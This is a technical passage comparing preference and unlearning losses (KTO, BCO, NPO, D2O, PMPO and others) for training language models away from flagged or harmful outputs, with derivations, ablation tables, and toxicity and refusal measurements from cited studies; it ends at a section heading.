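Before designing KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues tried a cruder method that trained on stored answers, with a reward of +1 for each preferred answer and −1 for each rejected one. It used a simplified form of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. It did as well as DPO on every model except the largest, which had 30 billion parameters, but it was sensitive to its settings. Simple good and bad labels seemed to be enough with a suitable loss function.

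They then tested KTO on four Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and three Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those that supervised fine-tuning would use as targets. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate written examples with the ordinary prediction loss. KTO and DPO performed similarly when applied after supervised fine-tuning. Without it, KTO did better on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, while the Pythia models showed no significant difference. Part of KTO's lead arose because DPO without supervised fine-tuning produced rambling answers and invented whole conversations.

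The earlier test with one response per prompt used Mistral-7B. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model's answers beat the reference answers in 60.0% of cases after DPO, 65.2% after KTO on all the data, and 63.1% after KTO on one response per prompt. These differences are within the margin of error. The gap was larger with human judges, who preferred the KTO model's answers to the reference answers 72.9% of the time and the DPO model's 62.1%, with 214 comparisons for each.

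In the test that discarded 90% of the desirable examples, the researchers raised λ_D to 13.33 to compensate. Flagged safety data usually have the opposite imbalance, with a few bad answers among many acceptable ones, so KTO's lead over DPO in that test is little help in estimating how many violations KTO needs in its training data.

#### What the ablations show

The team also changed parts of the loss one at a time, training a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback. The scores are percentages of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks:

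| Loss | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO without the baseline | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with −ln σ instead of 1 − σ | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO without any flattening | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO with λ_D = 0.5 and λ_U = 1 | 47.0 | 30.5 |

The version with −ln σ keeps pushing hard on bad responses far above the baseline, which would fix the neglect described above, but it lowered scores on both tests by about 10 points. Removing the flattening, so that every example gets the same push at any distance from the baseline, ruined the model's reasoning score. The flattening protects ability on these data, where "undesirable" only meant that an answer had lost a comparison. Carefully checked safety labels contain fewer mistakes, so the benefit might be smaller there.

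The last row is relevant to Ethayarajh and colleagues' advice on choosing the weights. With n_D desirable and n_U undesirable examples, they generally recommend keeping λ_D n_D / (λ_U n_U) between 1 and 1.5, presumably because most benchmarks reward good answers more than they penalize bad ones. For tasks such as toxicity prevention, they suggest that a ratio below 1 may work better. They report no toxicity experiment to support this, and in their own results, counting undesirable examples twice as much as desirable ones cut the reasoning score from 52.6 to 30.5. A milder setting, λ_D = 0.75, lowered the score on each test by only about two points.

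With 1,000 flagged answers and 99,000 acceptable ones, λ_U would have to be 99 for the two groups to count equally. That would also multiply the effect of every answer wrongly labeled bad by 99. In the earlier example where 1% of answers were harmful, only 13% of the bad labels were correct, so most of the extra weight would push the model away from acceptable answers.

Jindal and colleagues also found that removing desirable examples from the training data hurt performance more than removing undesirable ones. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, and a judge model chose its answers over the original model's in 65.9% of cases, after an adjustment for ties. They measured overall quality, so their results would not show whether the model had stopped a particular behavior.

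Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that if the learning rate (the size of each training step) is too high, the log-ratios of desirable and undesirable responses both fall. KTO can therefore make good answers less likely along with bad ones, as DPO did in the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues.

### Binary classifier optimization

Jung and colleagues start from a different idea. They treat the policy as a classifier, whose evidence that a response is good is β times its log-ratio, and train it with the usual classification loss. Let a be this quantity for a good response and b for a bad one. They prove that

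$$-\ln\sigma(a-b)\;<\;-\ln\sigma(a)-\ln\sigma(-b)$$

The left side is the DPO loss on the pair, and the right side is the classification loss on the two responses. Since −ln σ(t) equals ln(1 + e^{−t}), the right side is

$$\ln\big[(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{b})\big]=\ln\big(1+e^{\,b-a}+e^{-a}+e^{b}\big)$$

and the left side is ln(1 + e^{b−a}). The two extra terms, e^{−a} and e^{b}, are positive, which proves the inequality. The classification loss has a separate term for each response, so the good and bad examples don't have to come in pairs. Driving it down also forces the DPO loss down.

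The classification loss is not much use as a bound if it is far above the DPO loss. Suppose the good response has reward a = 4 and the bad one has reward b = 2. The DPO loss is 0.13, but the classification loss is 2.15, almost entirely because the bad response has a positive reward. Jung and colleagues therefore subtract a shift, δ, from both rewards. The bound still holds, and it is tightest when δ is halfway between a and b. With δ = 3, the classification loss falls to 0.63. In training, δ is a moving average of the mean reward of the good examples and the mean reward of the bad ones.

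The shift brings back a moving baseline. Without it, the loss would place the dividing line at the reference model's probabilities, with good responses above it and bad ones below. Because the shift moves this line, a bad response can become more likely than it was under the reference model and still stay below the line, as long as good responses have gained more.

BCO differs from KTO most in how it treats a bad response above the baseline. It pushes down bad responses with strength βσ(b − δ), which grows from near zero far below the baseline to nearly β far above it. With β = 0.1 and a log-ratio 40 above the baseline, BCO's push is almost twice as strong as it is at the baseline, whereas KTO's falls to 7% of its baseline strength. BCO therefore keeps pushing down violations that KTO barely affects, but also good answers mislabeled as bad.

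The two losses also differ when annotators disagree. If 90% of the labels on a response are bad, BCO's loss is lowest when b − δ is −ln 9, or about −2.2, which puts the log-ratio 22 below the baseline. KTO's loss has no minimum at a finite log-ratio. If all the labels are bad, neither loss has one, and perfectly optimizing either would reduce the response's probability to zero.

#### Correcting for different prompts

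In the example of a model that writes well and codes badly, the good and bad labels come from different kinds of prompts. BCO corrects for this by multiplying the loss on each bad example by

$$\frac{p^+(x)}{p^-(x)}$$

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of the prompt among the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. A small classifier estimates the ratio from the wording of the prompt. If a coding prompt is nine times as common among the thumbs-downs, the bad label on it counts one ninth as much.

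The correction could do harm if applied carelessly to safety labels. Requests for poison recipes, for example, may appear almost only in the bad data, because testers write such prompts to provoke violations and then record the failures. If the classifier gives such a prompt a 2% chance of coming from the good data, the ratio is 0.02/0.98, and the bad label loses 98% of its weight. Adding good refusals of the same prompts to the data would prevent this.

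Jung and colleagues also tried the reverse correction, which leaves the bad examples unchanged and gives more weight to good examples whose prompts resemble those in the bad data. This version would preserve the safety labels. It was the best method on feedback about answers from Llama-2-7b-chat, but did worse than BCO without correction on feedback about answers from GPT-3.5.

#### Results against KTO

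On Anthropic's HH preference data, KTO improved the model's win rate by about half as much as DPO did. The classification loss alone also did worse than DPO. With the shift added, it did about as well as DPO, and better in two of the four combinations of model and dataset.

The researchers then took good examples mainly from one kind of task and bad examples mainly from another. When only a quarter of the data came from prompts with both a good and a bad answer, KTO made the model worse than it started on the task that supplied the bad examples, while BCO still improved it. On simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from three models, BCO consistently beat the version without the prompt correction, and KTO failed to improve the smaller of two base models on two of the three datasets. On the data from GPT-3.5's answers, the model trained with the classification loss alone won 12.18% of comparisons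 with GPT-3.5. Adding the shift raised this to 13.75%, and adding the prompt correction as well raised it to 16.16%.

These comparisons may understate KTO's performance, because Jung and colleagues used one learning rate for all the methods, and Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO's best learning rate is usually 2 to 10 times DPO's. The results do suggest that −ln σ does not always perform as poorly as it did in the KTO ablations, since BCO uses the same curve with a different baseline. In all the win-rate tests, GPT-4 judged qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail, so the tests provide no direct evidence about safety.

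Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues (2026), in *GuardPaint*, apply BCO to safety labels for images. Their system detects nudity or violence while an image is forming and repaints the unsafe region. They trained the repainting model on examples labeled safe or unsafe, weighting nudity examples 5 times and violence examples 12 times as heavily as safe ones. They also confined the baseline to a narrow range, so that an unsafe example on which the model has not yet changed keeps at least 18% of its maximum influence on the update, however much the model has changed elsewhere. The full system reduced successful attacks on several image generators, but it also includes a detector and a step that selects among candidate repairs, so the result does not isolate BCO's contribution.

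### Safety tests of KTO

In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of KTO on harmful prompts. They worked on Singlish, an English creole with influences from Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and built prompts from posts on Singaporean forums. They started with SEA-Lion, an 8-billion-parameter model for Southeast Asian languages that had no specific safety training. For each unsafe prompt, the undesirable response was SEA-Lion's own unsafe answer, and the desirable response was a refusal written by GPT-4o. Safe prompts had only a desirable response, SEA-Lion's original answer.

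Each method trained on 25,000 samples. The test used 12,500 unsafe and 12,500 safe prompts, with one classifier to detect toxic answers and another, plus a check of opening phrases, to detect refusals:

| Training | Toxic answers to unsafe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SEA-Lion) | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
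| KTO | 5.5% | 76.5% | 3.4% |
| DPO | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO on unsafe prompts only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |

The paper's summary reports a 99% reduction in toxicity, but its measurements show a reduction of 83%, from 50.5% to 8.7%, after fine-tuning and KTO. The refusal rate reached 99.6%.

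The toxicity rate of 8.7% and the refusal rate of 99.6% add up to more than 100%, so at least 8.3% of the answers counted as both toxic and refusals. The toxicity classifier may have reacted to refusals that repeated offensive words from the prompt. At most 0.4% of the answers were toxic without being refusals, compared with at most 1.5% after fine-tuning alone and at most 5.5% after KTO alone. Imitating written refusals therefore accounted for most of the improvement, and KTO added slightly to it.

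KTO's advantage over DPO in this study came from its training data. DPO needs pairs, so Lim and colleagues used it only on unsafe prompts, where refusing was always the right answer, and the resulting model also refused 24.0% of safe requests. When they restricted KTO to the same prompts, the model refused 30.6% of safe requests. Adding desirable answers to safe prompts lowered this to 1.0%. Single-output labels have the benefit of allowing such unpaired examples, although a trainer could also pair each of these answers with an unnecessary refusal and use the pairs for DPO.

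#### Unstable training and a proposed fix

KL divergence spiked during KTO training unless the model was fine-tuned first. Lim and colleagues believe the spike led the model to concentrate on desirable examples and underfit the undesirable ones. The formula for the push supports that explanation. If the baseline jumps to 40, an undesirable response at zero gets 7% of the peak push, while a desirable response that has risen to 30 gets 79%.

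They also proposed a modified loss, KTO-S, which adds the baseline to positive log-ratios and subtracts it from negative ones. They wanted a response's influence to shrink as the policy drifts further from the reference model, but in standard KTO it can grow. For example, with β = 1 and a log-ratio of 10, raising the baseline from 5 to 10 makes the response's influence 38 times as strong.

KTO-S made training smoother and faster, but the safety results barely changed. Toxicity fell from 5.5% to 5.1% without fine-tuning and from 8.7% to 8.5% with it, and with fine-tuning, refusals of safe prompts rose from 1.0% to 4.1%. The KTO-S formula has a drawback for prohibitions. If the baseline is 20 and a bad response has a log-ratio of 20, KTO pushes on it at full strength, but KTO-S places it 40 from the center and pushes at 7% of full strength. At the same baseline, KTO-S never pushes harder than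 KTO on a response whose log-ratio has moved from zero, so its push on favored violations weakens sooner.

#### Beyond the training prompts

Some of the safety gains carried over to TOXIGEN, a set of machine-generated statements about 13 minority groups. SEA-Lion gave toxic answers to 19.5% of the prompts before the safety training, 9.8% after fine-tuning, 5.9% after fine-tuning and KTO, and 5.5% after fine-tuning and DPO. Average scores on general benchmarks changed by less than 3% in each of the three versions Lim and colleagues tested. None of their evaluations used jailbreaks, so the results apply only to ordinary toxic prompts.

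A broader comparison favors DPO. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) compared several training methods by testing the resulting models on data unlike their training data. On one such dataset, the two safety scores it reports were 0.905 and 0.917 for DPO and 0.785 and 0.803 for KTO. KTO also scored lower on proactivity, but slightly higher on factual accuracy and conciseness.

DPO can also reduce over-refusal. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) studied Hausa, a West African language. A model fine-tuned on a small set of high-quality examples refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. Adding DPO cut this to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt in the test. In Singlish, DPO had raised refusals of safe prompts from 1.2% to 24.0%. The Hausa model already refused too often before DPO, while the Singlish model did not, which may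 explain part of the difference. The Hausa study did not test KTO, so the Singlish experiment with matched prompts is still the clearest comparison of over-refusal under the two losses. In that experiment, the examples of safe requests affected over-refusal far more than the choice between KTO and DPO did.

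## Training on bad outputs alone with negative preference optimization

Safety teams often have many flagged failures but few good answers to go with them. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) point out in *Large Language Model Unlearning* that testers and users can easily supply bad examples, whereas people usually have to write the good ones. They trained a model to stop giving harmful answers and report better alignment than reinforcement learning from human feedback achieved, in 2% of the computing time.

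A negative-only loss trains on bad examples alone. It lowers the probability of those outputs but contains no information about what should replace them, so the main difficulty is keeping the rest of the model intact.

### Why gradient ascent collapses

The simplest negative-only method is gradient ascent, whose loss is the logarithm of the bad response's probability, ln π(y|x). This loss has no lower bound. Cutting the probability from 10% to 1% lowers the loss by 2.3, and so does cutting it from one in a billion to one in ten billion. The push against a response with probability p has strength 1 − p, as it did for single tokens, so it doesn't fade as p falls. Zhang and colleagues show the effect in a simple classifier that multiplies an input by a set of weights for each class and applies softmax. Once the unwanted class has a probability close to zero, each further step still changes its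 weights by almost the same amount.

When Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent to make a language model forget part of its training data, its general ability quickly fell to zero and it began to write gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse. Forgetting improved only briefly. On their smallest task, it peaked at the sixth training step and then became much worse. A trainer could stop early, but the best stopping point varied between tasks with no clear pattern.

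### Dropping the preferred response from DPO

The DPO loss on a pair of responses, divided by β, is

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sigma\big(\beta\ell_w-\beta\ell_l\big)$$

where ℓ_w and ℓ_l are the log-ratios of the preferred and the dispreferred response. A flagged answer has no preferred partner. Zhang and colleagues therefore delete ℓ_w and double the result, which gives negative preference optimization (NPO):

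$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\ln\sigma(-\beta\ell)=\frac{2}{\beta}\ln\left(1+\Big(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)^{\beta}\right)$$

This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by an adaptive weight:

$$W=\frac{2\,\pi^{\beta}}{\pi^{\beta}+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta}}=2\,\sigma(\beta\ell)$$

At the start of training the log-ratio is zero and W is 1, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. With β = 0.1, the weight then changes as follows:

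| Log-ratio of the bad response | Push relative to gradient ascent |
|---|---|
| +20 | 1.76 |
| 0 | 1 |
| −10 | 0.54 |
| −20 | 0.24 |
| −50 | 0.013 |

A 200-token answer reaches a log-ratio of −50 when each token has become about 22% less probable. NPO therefore almost stops lowering the probability of a long answer once each token has become modestly less probable. This protects the model's other abilities, but a reworded version of the same answer may still be likely.

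A smaller β delays the fading. As β approaches zero, W approaches 1 at every log-ratio and NPO turns into gradient ascent.

The NPO loss is the same, up to a scale factor, as the term for bad examples in BCO's classification loss with the shift fixed at zero. There is no moving baseline, so how strongly training lowers a flagged answer's probability depends only on how much that probability has changed from its value under the reference model. Minimizing the loss perfectly would reduce the probability of every flagged answer to zero.

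#### How slowly the parameters drift

Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO drifts more slowly than gradient ascent in the simple setting of logistic regression. This model predicts a yes-or-no label from a weighted sum of input features. They assume that there are at least as many features as examples to forget, and that the examples barely overlap, so changing the prediction for one hardly affects the others. They measure drift by how far the model's scores on these examples move. After t steps, the drift is roughly proportional to t under gradient ascent, but grows only like ln(1 + ct) under NPO, where c is a constant.

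Suppose gradient ascent lowers the log-probability of a single bad response by 1 at every step, or by 10,000 in 10,000 steps. With β = 0.1, NPO lowers it by about 29 in 100 steps, 53 in 1,000 steps and 76 in 10,000 steps. NPO's drift never stops completely, and Zhang and colleagues think some drift of this kind is probably unavoidable. The theorem doesn't cover deep networks or text in which good and bad answers share most of their words, so the evidence for language models has to come from experiments.

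### Forgetting 200 invented authors

NPO comes from research on unlearning, the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data from a finished model. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of unlearning with 200 fictitious authors and 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors, then try to make it forget some of them. Because the authors are invented, a model trained without the forgotten ones shows what perfect forgetting looks like. None of the methods that Maini and colleagues tried was effective.

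TOFU has two main measures. Model utility combines performance on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one trained without the forgotten authors. Zhang and colleagues count a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. This standard is fairly weak because it requires only that the test find no clear difference between the two models.

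The experiments applied NPO, gradient ascent, DPO, KTO and a method that teaches the model to answer "I don't know" to Llama-2-7B-chat. Most of these methods also had versions with a retain loss, which is an ordinary prediction loss on text about the authors the model should still remember.

| Share of authors to forget | Methods with forget quality above 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 1% | Several, with NPO close to perfect |
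| 5% | Only versions of NPO |
| 10% | Only versions of NPO, and only the one with a retain loss also kept most of its utility |
| 20% and 30% | Only NPO with a retain loss |
| 50% and 90% | NPO with a much heavier retain loss |

KTO's forget quality stayed below 0.05 when the model had to forget 5% or 10% of the authors. Zhou and colleagues also found near-zero forget quality for KTO at 10%, on two Llama models. KTO was designed for data with both good and bad labels, but a set of material to forget has only bad ones.

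Raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved forget quality as well as utility, which surprised Zhang and colleagues. They suggest that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes the facts, so the model writes fluent sentences with wrong details, much like a model that never learned about the author. From 2 to 5, utility kept rising but forget quality fell. Forgetting half the authors required a weight of 5, and forgetting 90% required a weight of 12. At those weights, much of the effect comes from the good data, so the results are weak evidence about training on bad examples alone.

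Other groups measured larger losses of utility or weaker forgetting. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024), which proposes a rival method, found that NPO reduced model utility by 17% on average when forgetting 1%, 5% and 10% of the authors. In *Learning What to Forget*, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) asked reworded questions and had a judge model score the worst case for each. By this measure, NPO reduced what a Llama-3.1-8B model could answer about the forgotten authors by only 48%.

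TOFU also measures how well a model forgets facts, which is different from refusing to cause harm. Its ideal is a model that confidently answers with invented details. For the poison request, that would be a fluent recipe with the wrong ingredients, which could still hurt someone. Training the model to answer "I don't know" did poorly, partly because the model then gave this answer to commonsense questions as well. A safety rule calls for a reply much closer to "I don't know", and Zhang and colleagues concede that such replies may be tolerable if the only aim is to prevent undesirable content. Matching a model that never saw the flagged recipe would not guarantee safety either, because such a model might work out the recipe from general chemistry.

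### Using the model's own answers as anchors

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, applied negative-only labels directly to harmful answers. They argue that the preferred answers in safety datasets are often toxic themselves, so training on pairs can reinforce harm. Their method, distributional dispreference optimization (D2O), keeps only the answers that people labeled bad. In place of a preferred answer, it uses K answers sampled from the model:

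$$-\ln\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ell_i-\alpha\,\ell_{\mathrm{bad}}\right)$$

Here ℓ_i is the log-ratio of the i-th sampled answer, and α and β are the weights on the bad answer and the samples. Each training step pushes the bad answer's probability down with a strength proportional to α and each sample's probability up with a strength proportional to β/K. The team used K = 11 samples, so a harmful answer among them gets only an eleventh of the upward push. Raising the samples' probability keeps the model close to its ordinary behavior.

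They trained Alpaca-7B on about 14,000 prompts with human safety labels. The table gives average scores from two models that Dai and colleagues had trained, one for harmfulness (lower is better) and one for helpfulness (higher is better):

| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca) | 1.36 | −11.86 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.21 | −12.01 |
| D2O without sampled answers | −0.91 | −13.49 |
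| DPO on the same number of human-labeled pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 |
| DPO on the full dataset | −3.16 | −13.28 |
| DPO with sampled answers as winners | −2.97 | −11.88 |
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 |

Without the sampled answers, D2O's loss is the NPO loss up to a constant factor, so the third row is a direct test of NPO on harmful answers. This version of D2O used no good answers, yet it reduced harmfulness far more than gradient ascent did and almost as much as DPO did on human-labeled pairs. But it had the lowest helpfulness score in the table.

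Yao and colleagues reported success with gradient ascent, in contrast to the weak result here. Their method, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, combined gradient ascent with training on uninformative replies and a KL penalty on normal data. Those additions may explain part of the difference.

D2O was the least harmful method, even compared with DPO trained on the full dataset, which had 23 times as many human labels. GPT-4 preferred D2O's answers to Alpaca's in 61.8% of comparisons, against 34.3% for the version without samples. In a blind evaluation on 200 prompts, two human raters also scored D2O as the least harmful. The harmfulness scores are averages, so they don't give the share of answers that still broke the rule.

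Much of D2O's success depended on how the anchors were sampled. Some came from the model when it was given extra instructions to behave morally. When all the anchors were sampled without these instructions, harmfulness was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.36 and much worse than with no anchors. Ordinary samples from an unsafe model are often unsafe, so raising their probability pulls the model back toward its old behavior. The instructed samples are in effect good examples that nobody had to label, and the method needs a model that can already produce them.

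Better anchors mainly improved helpfulness. With another model, Phi-3-mini, using GPT-4o to select higher-quality samples raised the helpfulness score from −2.16 to 0.78, while harmfulness barely changed, from −15.13 to −15.35.

### A KL term derived from the target

D2O's anchors limit how much the model changes, but less directly than a KL term would. Abdolmaleki and colleagues, who call their method PMPO, show that the KL term follows from the exclusion target.

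For one prompt, the exclusion target is π_ref(y)(1 − u(y))/(1 − q), where q is again the reference model's probability of breaking the rule and u(y) is 1 for bad outputs and 0 for good ones. To train a policy toward it, maximize the policy's average log-probability over outputs drawn from the target:

$$\frac{1}{1-q}\Big[\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\ln\pi(y)-\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,u(y)\ln\pi(y)\Big]$$

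The first sum covers everything the reference model might say. Apart from a constant, it equals −KL(π_ref‖π). The second sum is q times the average of ln π over bad outputs. Multiplying the whole expression by (1 − q)/q, which doesn't depend on the policy, leaves

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{bad}}\big[\ln\pi(y)\big]-\frac{1}{q}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

The first term alone is gradient ascent. The second preserves good answers by penalizing the policy when it stops giving answers the reference model gives. An objective that uses only good outputs doesn't need this second term, because it already trains the policy to keep producing them.

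#### What a fixed KL weight changes

In this derivation, the KL weight is 1/q, so it should be large on prompts where violations are rare and small where they are common. Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace it with a constant, β, for simplicity. This changes the target. If every prompt counts equally in the first term and β is greater than 1/q, the best policy still gives bad outputs with probability

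$$\frac{\beta q-1}{\beta-1}$$

Suppose a jailbreak makes the model break the rule 90% of the time. The derivation then gives a KL weight of about 1.1. With β = 2, the best policy would still break the rule 80% of the time. If violations make up only 10% of the answers, the weight should be 10. With β = 2, the objective then has no upper limit, so training can keep improving it by lowering the bad outputs' probability forever, as in gradient ascent.

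A β of 2 is exact when half the outputs are bad. Most of the PMPO experiments meet this condition because the researchers sampled four outputs at a time and labeled the two worst as bad. Flagged safety data has no fixed proportion of bad outputs.

#### Learning from failures alone

Abdolmaleki and colleagues ran experiments on simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid body stand, walk and run. Training on bad actions alone worked well when β was above 1, but performance could quickly collapse without the KL term. Training on good actions alone worked about equally well at every β from 0 to 2.

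They also trained a robot-stacking policy from 140,000 recorded attempts, many of them poor. Imitating all the recordings gave a reward of 24. Adding a loss on the good actions in the first 40,000 attempts raised this only to 26, whereas adding a loss on the bad actions raised it to 77. Using both losses gave 93. They built the dataset to make this effect strong and expect a smaller effect in more natural settings.

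The language experiment trained Gemma 2B on 500,000 user prompts, with a reward model ranking four answers to each. Learning from the two worst answers again required a β above 1. Learning from all four was fastest, but it also exploited flaws in the reward model soonest, and partway through training its answers became worse according to GPT-4. Answers were labeled bad only because they ranked in the lower half of their group, so the experiment shows that a model can learn from bad answers alone but doesn't test whether this can teach it a prohibition.

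Research on reasoning suggests that training on failures alone can be enough when the model is already strong. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), a program checks each answer and gives all its tokens a reward of +1 if the answer is right or −1 if it is wrong. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) used rewards of this kind to compare training on wrong answers alone with training on right answers alone. The two worked about equally well for models that were already strong, but right answers were more reliable for weak ones. Lowering the probability of failures helps only if the model's other likely outputs are good. A model that can already decline a poison request meets this condition better than one that has never learned to refuse, which fits D2O's dependence on instructed samples.

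### Choosing which tokens to forget

When Zhou and colleagues limited NPO to words marked as unwanted, the model still lost most of its usefulness. They suggest this happened because NPO can lower a token's probability by raising the scores of all the other tokens, which disturbs the rest of the distribution.

Later methods try to find the important tokens without outside help. Some, including a token-level version of NPO, reduce the penalty on tokens to which the model already assigns a low probability. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) argues that the model's confidence doesn't show which words carry the information. It instead weights tokens by entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token.

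Wu and Zhou (2026) combine entropy with a masking test in *Unlearning What Matters*. They hide the nouns in a question and measure how much the probability of each answer token changes. A large change suggests the token depends on the specific fact. They then apply NPO only to the highest-scoring 20% of tokens.

They tested this on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, and used MMLU to measure general knowledge. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, so effective unlearning lowers the first two columns and leaves the third unchanged:

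| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 64.1 | 46.3 | 57.9 |
| with NPO | 34.7 | 25.5 | 54.8 |
| with NPO on selected tokens | 32.8 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 75.9 | 54.3 | 66.3 |
| with NPO | 42.6 | 28.0 | 57.1 |
| with NPO on selected tokens | 40.8 | 25.4 | 61.6 |

Selecting tokens removed slightly more of the hazardous knowledge than NPO did, and recovered about half or more of the general knowledge that NPO had removed. The test is more relevant to safety than TOFU, but it measures what a model knows, not whether it would try to help. Wu and Zhou didn't test whether an attacker could bring the knowledge back.

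Yüce and colleagues treat a token as important, meaning specific to the forgotten material, if the model can make it unlikely without getting worse on the retained data. A small scorer learns to identify these tokens from the model's internal state at each token. It is trained during unlearning, in alternation with the model. They report a net score, which is the percentage drop in performance on the forgotten material minus the percentage drop on the retained material. On a test with ten real public figures, adding the scorer to NPO raised the net score from 8.5 to 18.9.

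The same scorer reached 58.7 with a different loss, which suggests that the choice of loss matters more than the choice of tokens. In a separate experiment on TOFU, with a 1-billion-parameter model, they tried this directly:

| Tokens penalized | Loss | Net score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct tokens, from existing labels | Gradient ascent | 39.5 |
| All tokens | Saturating loss | 41.5 |
| Tokens chosen by the scorer | Variant of the saturating loss | 78.1 |
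| Correct tokens, from existing labels | Saturating loss | 86.2 |

Gradient ascent still performed poorly even with perfect token labels. The saturating loss, which performed best in this comparison, is p^β ln p, where p is the token's probability. Its minimum is at p = e^(−1/β), which is about 14% for β = 0.5 and about one in 22,000 for β = 0.1. Below that point, training would make the token more likely again. This suits forgetting, because a model that never learned a fact would still guess it occasionally. But when the goal is to forbid a token, the loss still trains the model to give it a nonzero probability. A smaller β lowers that probability but also makes the loss more like gradient ascent.

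## How fast each loss suppresses an output and where the probability goes

Gradient ascent, unlikelihood training, NPO and KTO all lower the probability of a bad output, but they slow down at very different rates as the output becomes rare. None of them specifies what the model should produce instead.

### Four losses on one prompt

Suppose a model answers only one prompt, and training can change the logit of each possible response independently. This simplification isolates the effect of the loss. A real network generates responses token by token and computes every logit from shared parameters.

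Let p be the probability of the bad response and p_i that of another response i. Gradient ascent pushes the logits by

$$-(1-p)\ \text{ (bad response)},\qquad +p_i\ \text{ (any other response } i)$$

The other three losses also depend only on p, provided KTO's baseline stays fixed. By the chain rule, each of them pushes the logits by these same amounts multiplied by a common factor s. For unlikelihood, s is p/(1 − p). For NPO, it is the adaptive weight 2σ(βℓ), where ℓ is the log-ratio. For KTO, it is λ_U β σ(βz)(1 − σ(βz)), where z is the log-ratio minus the baseline. In the toy model, then, all four losses follow the same path at different speeds:

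$$\frac{d\ln p}{dt}=-s\,\Big[(1-p)^2+\sum_i p_i^2\Big]$$

Here t is the training time. Once p is small, the bracket is a number c between 1, when there are many equally likely alternatives, and 2, when there is only one. If c stays constant, the equation is easy to solve:

- Under gradient ascent, s is 1, so ln p falls at a steady rate and p falls exponentially.
- Under unlikelihood, s is about p, so dp/dt = −cp². This means that 1/p grows by c per unit of time, and p falls roughly as 1/(ct).
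- Under NPO, s is about 2(p/p_ref)^β, where p_ref is the reference model's probability. The quantity (p/p_ref)^(−β) then grows at the steady rate 2βc, so p falls as t^(−1/β).
- Under KTO, s is also proportional to (p/p_ref)^β once the log-ratio is far below the baseline, which gives the same power of t with a different constant.

The table follows a bad response that starts at 1%, with c = 1, β = 0.1, λ_U = 1 and KTO's baseline at zero:

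| Loss | Long-run fall | t = 10 | t = 100 | t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | e^(−t) | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 10⁻⁴³⁶ |
| NPO | t^(−10) | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻²⁵ |
| KTO | t^(−10) | 0.008 | 0.0008 | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Unlikelihood | 1/t | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.0009 |

None of the probabilities reaches zero. Late in training, doubling the time halves the probability under unlikelihood and divides it by about 1,000 under NPO and KTO.

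KTO starts slowly only because its strongest push is β/4, or 0.025, and a higher learning rate would make up for that. The common optimizer AdamW divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so the overall scale of the loss doesn't affect its updates anyway, as Zhang and colleagues note. This division can also undo some of the fading if the pushes on all examples shrink together.

The fading is easier to see in the strength of the push. This table gives NPO's weight, and the KTO and unlikelihood pushes as shares of their starting values:

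| Bad response's probability relative to the reference model | NPO | KTO | Unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| One thousandth | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.001 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.02 | 0.04 | 10⁻²⁰ |

After the output's probability has fallen a thousandfold, NPO still pushes it down with two thirds of its original strength, while unlikelihood has almost stopped. This comparison is fair to unlikelihood only when one token decides whether the response is bad. If training penalizes all 50 tokens of a response and each token's probability falls as 1/t, the probability of the whole response falls as t^(−50).

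### What replaces the flagged answer

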